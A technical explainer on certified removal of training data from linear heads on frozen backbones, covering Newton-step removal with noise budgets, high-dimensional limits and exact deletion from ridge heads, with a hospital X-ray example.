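# Certified removal on frozen feature extractors and what the backbone retains

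## Frozen backbones, linear heads and what a removal request asks for

Certified removal deletes a training example from a machine-learning model, with a proof that the result is almost indistinguishable from a model trained without it. The proofs work best for small linear models. Modern image and text systems are much larger, but many of them end in a small linear model, and the proofs apply to that part.

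Suppose a hospital wants software to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It downloads an image network trained by another organisation, leaves the network unchanged, and runs its own archive of labelled X-rays through it. For each X-ray the network returns a list of numbers, and the hospital trains a simple classifier on those lists. A year later, a patient whose X-ray is in the archive asks the hospital to delete her data. The hospital can easily erase the image file, but her X-ray also helped set the classifier's weights, and that influence is harder to remove.

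The downloaded network is the backbone, or feature extractor, written φ. It turns an input x into a vector of features φ(x), and it is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed. The classifier is the head. For a yes-or-no question, the head is a vector w with one weight per feature, and its score for an X-ray is the weighted sum w·φ(x). For several classes, it is a matrix W with one column per class. The head is much smaller than the backbone. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (Quan, Wu and Montana, 2026) uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that produces 768 features per image. A ten-class head for it has 7,680 weights, while the backbone has tens of millions.

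Google's *CXR Foundation Model* is a real example of a network like the hospital's. In its documentation, Google suggests training classifiers for fractures, collapsed lungs or misplaced tubes on the network's features, with a small amount of labelled data. A hospital computes each X-ray's features once and can reuse them for any number of classifiers.

Training only a linear head on a frozen backbone appeals mostly because it needs few labels and little computing. Expert labels for medical images are scarce and expensive, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the main obstacles to using large models in clinics, along with computing demands and privacy rules. Microsoft, which sells such tools, says a classifier on medical-image features typically trains in under a minute on an ordinary processor. The results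 can still be accurate. Quan and colleagues reached 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a linear head on frozen DINOv2 features. They describe this setup as dominant in healthcare, finance and legal services.

Freezing the backbone also makes deletion look simple, because the hospital's patients have influenced only the head. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) drew that conclusion for backbones trained on public data, writing that "we only need to worry about data removal from the linear model". Whether removing data from the head is enough depends partly on the backbone's own training data and partly on what the person asking for removal wants.

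### Three requests under one name

The patient wants example deletion. She identifies particular training data and wants the model to be as if the hospital had never used them. Her data form the forget set, F, and the rest of the training set D is the retain set, R.

In Europe, her request rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that whether Article 17 covers trained models as well as stored records is still in dispute. The EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, states in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a developer processed data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset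 or even the model. When considering such a drastic order, the regulator may take into account whether retraining would fix the problem.

Many deletions of training examples involve no dispute. *AMNESIA* (2026), a benchmark for medical unlearning, lists consent withdrawals, revised diagnoses and corrected records as steady sources of new requests. An operator may also want to delete examples that an attacker planted to corrupt the model.

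Now suppose the hospital's radiologists decide that the software is unreliable on fractures and should stop reporting them. They want output suppression, a limit on what the model returns, regardless of whose data it learned from. With a linear head, they can do this quickly by deleting the fracture column of W. *Pre-Forgettable Models* (2025) describes a similar method for disease classification. Each disease has its own prompt, a short set of learned vectors that enters the frozen network alongside the image, and removing the prompt takes the disease out of the model's answers without changing the network. Copyright holders also ask for output suppression when a generator draws pictures too close to their characters, as do people who want a search engine to stop listing pages about them. In 2019 the European Union's highest court required Google to hide such results in the member states,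 without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

Concept removal requires more, because the model must no longer hold a piece of knowledge or an ability in any form that a user could access. Requests for it usually come from safety researchers and policymakers, who worry that large models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons or attack computer networks. Some of them have proposed unlearning as the way to remove those capabilities. In the hospital, a privacy officer might similarly want to prevent anyone from inferring a patient's sex from the stored features.

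A request to remove a concept doesn't come with a list of examples to delete. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an illustration. A developer could drop every copyrighted picture of him from the training data and still leave in snapshots of people in Halloween costumes. Dropping everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would do a lot of other damage. Someone has to make a policy decision about where the concept ends. The patient's request requires no such decision once the hospital has found her images.

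Confusing example deletion with another kind of removal request can hurt people. A head trained without a patient's X-ray will very probably still read that X-ray correctly, because thousands of similar images remain in the archive. A correct answer on the forget set therefore doesn't mean that example deletion has failed, yet some methods aim for wrong answers on that set. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) treats unlearning as enforced misclassification, and warns that a patient who invokes her right to be forgotten might have her future scans misread.

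Output suppression is also sometimes presented as unlearning. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) examined deep networks after class unlearning, which makes a network stop recognising a whole class. It reports that the procedures mostly realigned the final classifier and left the features as they were.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for example deletion and to call everything else suppression, editing, refusal or another suitable term. But the term is also used more broadly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, uses it for both methods that try to erase knowledge and methods that only control behaviour. *Position* still offers a good test for any claim of unlearning, which is to ask what guarantee the claim makes and what model it uses for comparison.

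### The retrained reference and certified removal

For deleting examples, the standard of comparison is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on R, which cannot depend on F. Training usually involves randomness, so the reference is strictly a distribution over models, and a deletion procedure is exact if its output has the same distribution. Researchers often call retraining the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because retraining determines which examples influenced the parameters but doesn't settle what the new model can output.

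If a hospital's linear head trains in under a minute, the hospital can retrain it without a patient's data when that patient asks for removal. Faster procedures start to matter when requests arrive in a stream, or when the data are spread across many hospitals that would all have to take part in retraining. California law also sets a deadline, giving a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90.

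A fast deletion procedure usually produces a model close to the retrained reference but not identical to it. Guo and colleagues use a small example to show that close weights alone are a poor guarantee of removal. Their example is a linear regression trained with a penalty on large weights, where each training example has a feature that no other example has. The weight on that feature is non-zero if the example was in the data and zero if it was not. If a deletion procedure shrinks one of these weights to 0.001, the new model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that weight knows the example was in the data.

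Certified removal therefore compares probabilities. Let A be the randomised training algorithm, and let M be the removal mechanism, which takes the trained model A(D), the dataset D and the example x, and returns an updated model. M performs (ε, δ)-certified removal for A if, for every dataset D, every example x in it and every set T of possible models,

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ

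P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) + δ

where D∖x is the dataset without x. In words: pick any property that a model might have. The chance that the updated model has the property and the chance that a retrained model has it differ by at most a factor of e^ε, give or take δ. With both numbers at zero the two distributions coincide and removal is exact. The randomness comes from noise that the developer adds at training, which covers the small error left by the removal step, a single Newton update of the weights.

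Guo and colleagues set ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 in their experiments with pretrained backbones. Since e¹ is about 2.72, a property that 10% of retrained heads would have may appear in 3.7% to 27.2% of heads after removal. A property that no retrained head could have may appear in at most one in ten thousand heads after removal.

That is a looser promise than "almost indistinguishable" suggests. Suppose an observer sees a single head and must decide whether the hospital produced it by removal or by retraining. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses bounds of this form as limits on the observer's probabilities of a false alarm, P_FA, and a missed detection, P_MD. Both P_FA + e^ε · P_MD and e^ε · P_FA + P_MD must be at least 1 − δ. If removal and retraining are equally likely beforehand, then at ε = 1 the observer can be right at most 73% of the time, compared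 with 50% by guessing. An observer who accepts false alarms in only 1% of cases will detect at most 2.7% of the heads that went through removal. The guarantee is therefore stronger against an observer who needs to be sure than against one who will settle for a likely guess.

These inequalities take their form from differential privacy (DP), a property of a training procedure. DP requires that, for any two datasets that differ in one example, the probabilities of any outcome differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ in the looser version. No single person's data can then change the trained model's distribution by much. According to NIST, the US standards institute, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed DP. NIST has also published guidelines for judging vendors' claims about it.

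Certified removal is a weaker requirement than DP. DP limits the influence of every example from the start, while certified removal lets the original model depend heavily on the patient's X-ray and limits that dependence only after the removal step. A model trained with DP meets the definition of certified removal without a removal step, since retraining without her X-ray would have given nearly the same distribution. But a model that allows certified removal need not be differentially private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and copies the label of the closest one, is not, yet its owner can remove an example perfectly by deleting it. Most models trained with DP also lose a good deal of accuracy. Guo and colleagues place certified removal between the extremes of retraining, which takes computing time, and DP, which reduces accuracy.

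All of these definitions concern training examples. To study concepts, researchers train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on frozen features to test whether they reveal a given class or attribute. A probe has the same structure as the hospital's head but is used for measurement. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses a typical set-up, attaching a probe to the output of each building block of a frozen chest X-ray network and training only the probes. If a probe can tell men's X-rays from women's, the features carry that information. If it can't, the information may still be present in a form that no linear classifier can use, or in a part of the network that the probe was not trained on. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) found an example of the second case in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal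 in Chest Radiography*, where small marks were undetectable in a network's summary of the whole image but clearly detectable in its features for the patch that contained them.

Suppose the hospital now adopts a removal procedure that meets the definition. It can give the patient a head certificate, a guarantee of certified removal that covers the head's weights, with the backbone held fixed. It could show the same certificate to the radiologists who wanted fractures gone from the reports and to the privacy officer who wanted sex gone from the features. Which of the three requests does the certificate satisfy?

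## Removing examples from a logistic head: Newton step, noise and budget

Head certificates exist for requests like the patient's, to delete one X-ray from the training data. Guo and colleagues showed how to produce one when the head is a logistic classifier, a common choice for yes-or-no questions. The hospital adds random noise once, when it trains the head. For each deletion request, it corrects the weights in a single step and updates a running total of the error these steps may have left. Once the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the hospital retrains the head.

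### Training with a random tilt

A logistic head converts its score w·φ(x) into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−w·φ(x))). Let the label y be +1 for an X-ray with a collapsed lung and −1 for one without. The loss on that X-ray is ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−y w·φ(x))), which is close to zero when the head is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Over a training set D of n X-rays, the hospital minimises

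L_b(w; D) = Σ ℓ(w·φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b·w

The second term penalises large weights. Here ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the loss bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, w*, so training has only one solution.

The last term only serves to make removal possible. The hospital draws its coefficients b, one per weight, at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and keeps them secret. They tilt the training objective slightly and move its minimum in a random direction. The hospital also rescales the features so that every φ(x) has length at most 1, because the proofs rely on this bound.

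### The Newton step

At w* the gradient of the loss, meaning its slope in every direction, is zero. Deleting the patient's X-ray takes her contribution out of the sum, and the gradient of what remains is −Δ, where

Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*·φ(x), y)

is the slope that her X-ray and its share of the penalty used to supply. The lowest point has therefore moved. How far it has moved depends on the curvature of the retained loss, which the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes. A Newton step uses the slope and the curvature at w* to estimate where the new lowest point is and jumps there:

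w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

If the loss had the same curvature everywhere, the Newton step would give exactly the retrained weights. This is the case for squared error, so a head trained with it needs no noise. The curvature of a logistic loss varies with the weights, so w⁻ is only close to the retrained weights.

For a head with d features, building H takes roughly n·d² operations and inverting it takes roughly d³. The hospital can do most of the building at training time, before any removal request arrives. Inversion is fast for a head of ordinary size. With the 768 features of DINOv2, d³ is about 450 million, which a modern processor gets through in well under a second. *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Hessian in the published pseudocode appears to omit the penalty's contribution, so that line is worth checking before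 using the code.

### Why a small error still leaks, and how noise hides it

The error left by the step shows up in the gradient residual u, the gradient of the retained loss at w⁻. It is zero only if w⁻ is exactly the retrained head. Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues limits its length:

‖u‖ ≤ γ(n−1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖² ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n−1))

C is the maximum length of one example's gradient, and γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. For a logistic head with rescaled features, C = 1 and γ = 1/4.

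The middle expression contains a square because the Newton step's error comes only from the change in curvature along the step. Doubling the step's length doubles that change and also doubles the distance over which its effect builds up. The right-hand expression replaces the step's length with an upper bound. The penalty alone guarantees a curvature of at least λ(n−1), and Δ has length at most 2C, so the step is at most 2C/(λ(n−1)) long.

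A small residual does not by itself certify removal, for the same reason that close weights do not. Suppose the hospital had trained without the random tilt, and an observer has the new head and all the retained X-rays. The observer can compute the gradient of the retained loss at the head's weights. This gradient is zero for a retrained head and u for a head that went through removal, so any non-zero value reveals the removal. The direction of u may also carry information about the deleted X-ray.

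With the tilt, the same calculation gives −b for a retrained head and u − b for an updated one. The observer doesn't know b, so they must judge whether the one random vector they see came from a Gaussian centred on zero or one centred on u. If u is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap almost completely.

Suppose that shifting the noise by any vector of length up to ε′ changes its probability density by at most a factor of e^ε, and that the residual is never longer than ε′. Theorem 2 then guarantees that the densities of the updated and retrained heads also differ by at most a factor of e^ε. The bound carries over from the noise to the heads because each value of b − u corresponds to exactly one set of weights. The limit ε′ must not depend on the particular b that the hospital drew.

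Theorem 3 applies this to two kinds of noise. The bell-curve noise described above gives (ε, δ)-certified removal if its standard deviation is σ = cε′/ε, with δ = 1.5·e^(−c²/2). Noise whose density falls exponentially with the length of b gives the stricter guarantee with δ = 0. But with 768 features, and δ = 0.0001 for the bell-curve noise, a typical vector of the exponential kind is about six times as long as a typical bell-curve vector for the same ε and ε′, and the gap widens as features are added.

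### The removal budget

An operator normally chooses σ, ε and δ first and then asks how much residual they can hide. Rearranging Theorem 3 gives the removal budget:

budget = σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

The full procedure is as follows.

1. At training, draw b, minimise L_b and set the running total β to zero.
2. When a deletion request arrives, calculate the Newton step and an upper bound on the residual it leaves. Add that bound to β.
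3. If β is still within the budget, replace the head by w⁻.
4. If β is over the budget, draw a new b, retrain on the remaining data and set β back to zero.

The residual bounds for successive deletions can be added. A head with residual u exactly minimizes a loss whose linear term has coefficient b − u instead of b, so the next Newton step still starts from an exact minimum. That step adds its own residual, so after T deletions the total residual is at most T times the bound for one deletion.

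For a hospital archive of a million X-rays with λ = 0.01, the worst-case residual is 4 × ¼ × 1²/(0.01² × 1,000,000), or 0.01 per deletion. With δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39, so at σ = 1 and ε = 1 the budget is about 0.228. That covers 22 deletions, and the hospital must retrain at the 23rd. With λ = 0.0001, the worst-case residual would be 100 per deletion, and the budget would not cover even one.

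The certificate somewhat overstates what an observer could learn. A normal distribution with σ = 1 shifted by 0.228 is hard to distinguish from an unshifted one. By direct calculation, the observer's best success rate is about 55%, well below the 73% that the definition allows. If the observer accepts false alarms in only 1% of cases, they detect about 1.8% of the heads that went through removal, against a limit of 2.7%.

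The guarantee also assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss. In practice an optimiser stops slightly short, which leaves a gradient residual before any deletion. Guo and colleagues note that their result extends to this case with a small extra error term. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, warn that certificates from Newton steps can become meaningless when training stops far from convergence. A cautious operator would measure the gradient norm at the end of training and start β at that value instead of zero.

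### A bound that uses the actual data

A million X-rays for 22 deletions is a poor return, and the worst-case bound is largely to blame. It assumes that the data add no curvature beyond the penalty's, that the deleted X-ray pulled on the weights as hard as any example could, and that all the feature vectors point the same way. Real datasets are nothing like that. Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second bound that the operator computes for the deletion at hand:

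‖u‖ ≤ γ · ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖

X is the matrix of retained features, with one row per X-ray, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Standard numerical routines estimate ‖X‖ quickly, and everything else on the right-hand side comes from the Newton step the operator has already calculated.

The saving comes mostly from ordinary examples. If the head gives an X-ray's correct label a probability of 99%, the gradient of its loss is only a hundredth of its maximum length. The bound scales with the square of the step's length, so a removal that moves the weights a tenth as far uses a hundredth as much of the budget. In distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, Guo and colleagues found that the data-dependent bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound. The true residual was much smaller still, so even the data-dependent bound uses up the budget faster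 than necessary.

In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) ran the same algorithm on the same pair of digits over a range of settings. The table shows the average number of deletions before the head needed retraining.

| λ | Accuracy, σ = 1 | Deletions, σ = 1 | Accuracy, σ = 10 | Deletions, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.6 | 91.9% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.8 | 93.2% | 9.3 |
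| 0.001 | 95.8% | 16 | 95.4% | 132 |
| 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 92.6% | 1,640 |

With λ = 0.001, σ = 10 and about 12,000 training images, the worst-case bound is about 83 per deletion. The budget at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 is only 2.28, so the worst-case bound would not allow even one deletion. Using the data-dependent bound, the head handled 132.

The table also helps the operator choose λ and σ, which must be set before training. A larger σ increases the budget proportionally, and a larger λ makes each deletion use less of it. Both can reduce accuracy, but a larger λ also limits the effect of the noise, because the random tilt moves the weights by H⁻¹b and a strong penalty keeps that movement small. With σ = 10 and almost no penalty, the noise damages the head so much that it loses accuracy and supports no deletions. Raising λ to 0.001 improves both accuracy and the number of deletions supported.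 At λ = 0.01, the penalty holds the weights too close to zero to fit the digits well, and accuracy is the same at either noise level. An operator who wants more deletions should therefore raise λ and σ together and stop when accuracy on held-out data starts to fall.

### Results on frozen features

Guo and colleagues tested the method on two frozen backbones. (They also extended the guarantee to backbones trained with differential privacy on private data, and tried that on photographs of house numbers.)

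Their larger test used 100,000 photographs from each of ten classes in LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. The backbone was ResNeXt-101, an image network that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures and then refined on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They trained ten yes-or-no heads instead of one ten-class head, each on the photographs of one class and an equal number drawn from the others. Deleting a photograph then requires updating only the heads that were trained on it.

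The second test used features from the language model RoBERTa on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative.

| | LSUN scenes | SST sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ResNeXt-101 | RoBERTa |
| Accuracy with no support for removal | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| Time to train the head | 124 s | 61.5 s |
| Time for one removal | 0.48 s | 0.07 s |

Supporting more than 10,000 removals on LSUN lowered the head's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. On SST, the head also supported many removals with a small loss of accuracy.

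The LSUN loss, which Guo and colleagues call small, increases the number of mistakes by nearly half. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the operator has to act. Ten thousand separate removals take about 80 minutes with the Newton step, while retraining after each one would take two weeks. But an operator who is allowed to collect requests for a day can delete that day's photographs together, retrain for two minutes overnight and keep the full 88.6% accuracy. Most legal deadlines allow far more than a day. For a single head of this size, the Newton step makes sense only if deletions must take effect within seconds. It is more attractive to an operator with thousands of heads on the same features, because retraining them all at two minutes each takes much longer.

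### Deletions that use up the budget quickly

The average number of deletions doesn't show how much more of the budget some examples use than others. When Guo and colleagues ranked the handwritten digits by how far removing each one moved the weights, misshapen 3s and 8s ranked highest and typical ones lowest. Few other examples affect the weights in the same way as an unusual one, while a typical example has thousands of near-copies with the same effect. In the hospital, removing a patient with an unusual chest would use much more of the budget than removing a patient with an ordinary one.

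Benarroch and colleagues measured a similar spread on frozen DINOv2 features, in a task based on NYU-Depth, a dataset of indoor scenes. The noise needed for the same certificate varied about tenfold between training points. They propose adding noise at deletion time instead, in an amount suited to the deleted point, so that a head receives no noise if its owner never gets a request. Their certificate covers only one request, not a sequence, and the amount of noise reveals a little about the deleted point. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) tries to reduce the noise by setting it according to the curvature of the loss on the retained data instead of the worst case over all datasets.

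Deleting in batches saves computation but can use more of the budget. The worst-case bound for a batch of m examples grows with m², because the operator computes the curvature once for the whole batch instead of after each deletion. In the example with a million X-rays, 22 deletions made one at a time use 0.22 out of a budget of 0.228. Deleting the same 22 in one batch would need 4.84, and even a batch of five would exceed the budget. The data-dependent bound is less restrictive. On the handwritten digits, its running total rose roughly linearly for both single deletions and batches of ten.

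Real deletion batches are also rarely random. A clinic might withdraw all its patients' X-rays, or everyone with a certain diagnosis might opt out. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, argue that Newton-based removal breaks down on such batches. The effects of random deletions on the weights partly cancel out, but those of similar examples add up, so the Newton step is longer and the curvature changes more along it. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between the updated and the retrained model widened as the deletions became more skewed. They recommend taking several short steps, each within a region where the curvature estimate is reliable.

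Those tests used a small neural network with every layer trained, and curvature is much harder to control in such a network than in a linear head. The theorems of Guo and colleagues hold for any batch of deletions, random or not. So if a logistic head receives a lopsided batch, the certificate stays valid, but retraining will probably be needed sooner.

An attacker can bring it forward on purpose. Marchant and colleagues consider someone who controls a few user accounts, contributes slightly altered examples and later asks for their erasure. The attacker keeps the labels and changes the features within a small limit, searching for the changes that make the data-dependent bound as large as possible. The attack had a large effect on every dataset they tried:

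| Dataset | Deletions before retraining, normal data | Deletions before retraining, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.2 |
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 72 | 19 |
| Clothing photographs | 119 | 39 |
| Motion-sensor recordings | 42 | 9.0 |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the operator would have no warning before the erasure requests arrived. The attacker also doesn't need to see the operator's data. On the ten digits, poisoned points designed using similar data from elsewhere cut the figure to 19.0, compared with 18.5 for an attacker with full access.

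The poisoned points don't weaken the certificate, because the algorithm retrains whenever the budget runs out, but the extra retraining removes the time savings that were the reason for using the method. This is a minor problem for a head that retrains in two minutes and a significant one for an operator with thousands of heads. Marchant and colleagues attacked classifiers that worked directly on pixels and sensor readings. With a frozen backbone, the attacker would also have to find an altered image that produces the features he wants, which is easier if he can download the same backbone and experiment with it.

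The defences discussed all have drawbacks. An operator could refuse training examples with unusually large influence, but this could also exclude honest examples that are unusual, such as X-rays of rare conditions. A stronger penalty or more noise makes the head less sensitive to any one example but also less accurate.

### When there are about as many features as examples

LSUN has far more photographs than features, but many users of frozen backbones have few labelled examples. A hospital that trains a logistic head on 768 features from 1,000 labelled X-rays has barely more examples than weights.

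The worst-case bound is useless when the numbers of features and examples grow together. Statisticians who study this setting usually keep the total penalty, λn, fixed as the dataset grows, so λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the bound 4γC²/(λ²(n−1)) grows with n. Zou and colleagues studied what a Newton step can still achieve in this setting and concluded that one step is unreliable even for deleting a single example.

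Their argument concerns the noise more than the step. They add exponential noise directly to the updated weights. If those weights are off by a distance r, the noise needed to hide the error changes a typical prediction by an amount proportional to √d · r/ε. After one Newton step, r shrinks roughly like 1/√n. When d is about as large as n, the two square roots cancel, so the damage to predictions stays the same however much data the operator collects. After a second step, r shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and the damage shrinks toward zero as n grows.

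Two steps suffice for a few deletions, and larger batches need more. For m deletions, the sufficient number of steps t satisfies

t > 1 + log₂((1 + α)/(1 − 3α)), where α = ln(m + 1)/ln n

With 25,000 examples, the formula gives two steps for up to three deletions and three steps for four. It is only a rough guide at this size because it describes very large datasets and ignores slowly growing factors. Zou and colleagues also tested the method on 25,000 film reviews with 12,610 features. The error after one step grew roughly in proportion to the number of deletions, m, as they raised it from 1 to 400.

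Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, traced the need for a second Newton step to the use of exponential noise. When there are many features, hiding the same error r takes a much shorter noise vector if the noise is Gaussian, and this changes a typical prediction by only about r/ε. One Newton step is then enough to remove batches of up to roughly n^(1/4) examples. In simulations with equal numbers of features and examples, the prediction error with exponential noise stayed level as both increased from 500 to 5,000, while with Gaussian noise it fell roughly as 1/√d.

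Guo and colleagues used Gaussian noise in their experiments, which is the better choice in this comparison but doesn't fix their worst-case bound. Zou and colleagues also ran their algorithm on simulated high-dimensional data with a strict ε of 0.1, and the updated heads' losses on the deleted examples often differed visibly from those of retrained heads.

It is safer to measure the error directly. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which the operator calculates the gradient on the retained data after each Newton step and takes another step if the gradient is too large. The procedure also replaces the inversion of H with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that avoids the d³ computation. The paper proves that, with about as many features as examples, one step per deletion is enough if the operator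 may keep a private, noise-free copy of the head and certifies each published version separately. Certifying the whole sequence of published versions together takes two steps per deletion. An operator who keeps only the noisy published head needs two steps for separate certificates and three for the whole sequence.

With a small dataset, though, the hospital should simply retrain without noise whenever a patient asks for a deletion. For 1,000 X-rays and λ = 0.01, the worst-case residual is 10, so covering a single deletion at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 would require σ of about 44. That noise could shift an X-ray's score by 4.4 in a typical draw, enough to turn a 90% probability of a collapsed lung into 10%. The data-dependent bound would allow less noise, but the hospital would gain little from it because retraining is fast. Zou and colleagues found that complete retraining took between 4 and 20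 Newton steps, and with 1,000 X-rays and 768 features, even 20 steps take seconds.

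## Exact deletion from a ridge head, and what two versions of it reveal

If the hospital trains its head with squared error instead of the logistic loss, it needs neither the noise nor the budget, and it can delete an X-ray exactly in under a second. But even with exact deletion, someone who saw the old head can often work out the patient's features and label by comparing it with the new one.

### Deletion by subtraction

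Statisticians use the name ridge regression for a linear model trained with squared error and a squared penalty on the weights, so this kind of head is a ridge head. The hospital codes its labels as numbers, for example 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 for a healthy one, and looks for the weights whose scores come closest to them. Let F be the matrix of features, with one row per X-ray, and Y the matrix of labels, with one column per class. The head W minimises

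‖Y − FW‖² + γ‖W‖²

where γ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at exactly one W:

W = (S + γI)⁻¹G, with S = FᵀF and G = FᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix. An X-ray with features f and label y adds ffᵀ to S and fyᵀ to G, and the archive affects the head only through these two sums. S and G are therefore sufficient statistics, and anyone who has them can compute the head without the X-rays. To delete an X-ray, the hospital subtracts its two terms and solves for W again.

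A small example shows the whole calculation. Take three X-rays with one feature each, and add a constant 1 to every feature vector to give the head an intercept. The vectors are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1), the labels are 1, 2 and 2 (severity grades, perhaps), and γ is 1. S has rows (14, 6) and (6, 3), and G is (11, 5). Adding 1 to the diagonal of S gives two equations for the weights:

15w₁ + 6w₂ = 11

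6w₁ + 4w₂ = 5

The head is (0.583, 0.375). Now the third patient asks for deletion. Her X-ray contributed a matrix with rows (9, 3) and (3, 1) to S, and (6, 2) to G. Subtracting both leaves

6w₁ + 3w₂ = 5

3w₁ + 3w₂ = 3

and the head becomes (0.667, 0.333). Retraining from scratch on the first two X-rays leads to the same two equations, so it gives the same head. Neither procedure involves any randomness, so this is certified removal with ε = 0 and δ = 0.

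The same method works for corrections. If a radiologist changes the third X-ray's grade from 2 to 3 instead of deleting the X-ray, S stays the same and G increases by (3, 1).

### Keeping a ledger

*ACU* (2025) applied this algebra to streams of deletions from a head on frozen pretrained features. Quan and colleagues extended it to streams that mix additions with deletions, and to data spread over many clients, such as hospitals that train one head together without pooling their X-rays. Each client runs the frozen backbone on its own images and sends the server only its changes to S and G. The server adds these changes to its running totals and computes the head from the totals. Because the totals are sums, the head doesn't depend on the order of requests or on how the X-rays are divided among the hospitals.

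The ledger's size depends on the number of features and classes, not on the number of X-rays. With 768 features, S has about 590,000 entries and takes 4.7 megabytes in double precision. A smaller summary would not be enough. Quan and colleagues prove that a server that receives only sums of features and labels can't always keep the head exact, because two batches with the same sums can lead to different heads.

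They give two ways to compute the new head. Variant A solves the equations afresh after every request, which takes roughly d³ operations for d features. Variant B stores the inverse T = (S + γI)⁻¹ and corrects it. For a single deletion the correction is

T⁻ = T + (Tf)(Tf)ᵀ / (1 − fᵀTf)

and the head moves by −(y − f·w) T⁻f. In the example, the old head gives the third X-ray a score of 2.125 against a label of 2, and T⁻f is (0.667, −0.333). The weights therefore move by (0.083, −0.042), which again leads to (0.667, 0.333).

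Variant B needs only about d² operations per deletion, but rounding errors build up over a long run of corrections. They grow fastest when the divisor, 1 − fᵀTf, is close to zero, which happens when the deleted example was so unusual that the head had little other data in that direction. In the example, the divisor is 0.375, well above zero. Quan and colleagues recommend going back to Variant A whenever the correction becomes numerically unstable, and resetting from the ledger periodically even when it doesn't.

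For a head with 768 features, Variant A is the sensible default. Quan and colleagues simulated 100 clients that repeatedly deleted a fifth of the original data. Each round took about 45 seconds with Variant A. The clients took about six of those seconds to compute their statistics, and coordinating them took most of the rest. A faster solver would not reduce the coordination time.

Numerical precision is the more important choice. When the server did its sums in single precision, the weights differed from those of central retraining by about 0.5% with Variant A and 0.01% with Variant B. A 0.5% difference may well be larger than the effect of one X-ray among thousands on the head. In double precision the difference fell to about one part in a billion, even though the backbone still computed its features in single precision.

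A difference of 10⁻⁹ does little to undermine the claim of exactness, because it is poor evidence that anyone deleted anything. Quan and colleagues measured differences of this size with no deletion, simply by splitting the same data among 10, 50 or 100 clients. A tiny remainder can reveal a deleted example in some cases, as Guo and colleagues showed with the shrunken weight. An operator who wants every bit to match can store the features as integer multiples of a small unit, because sums of integers subtract without rounding.

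Squared error is an unusual choice for classification, but it did not reduce accuracy in these tests. The table compares ridge heads with conventionally trained heads, which use the same kind of features but a logistic-type loss and many rounds of communication between clients.

| Dataset | Ridge head, central retraining | Ridge head, Variant B | Logistic-type head, retrained across clients |
|---|---|---|---|
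| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 86.4% | 86.4% | 85.7% |
| FeMNIST (handwritten characters) | 80.8% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.6% |

Quan and colleagues warn against reading much into the last column, since the heads differ in loss and training procedure. They also sent 200 deletion requests, one example at a time. Two earlier exact methods, FATS and Exact-Fun, could skip retraining for many requests but were slow whenever they couldn't, and they had to keep old checkpoints to restart from. The ridge heads took a short, steady time per request, and their total time was orders of magnitude lower.

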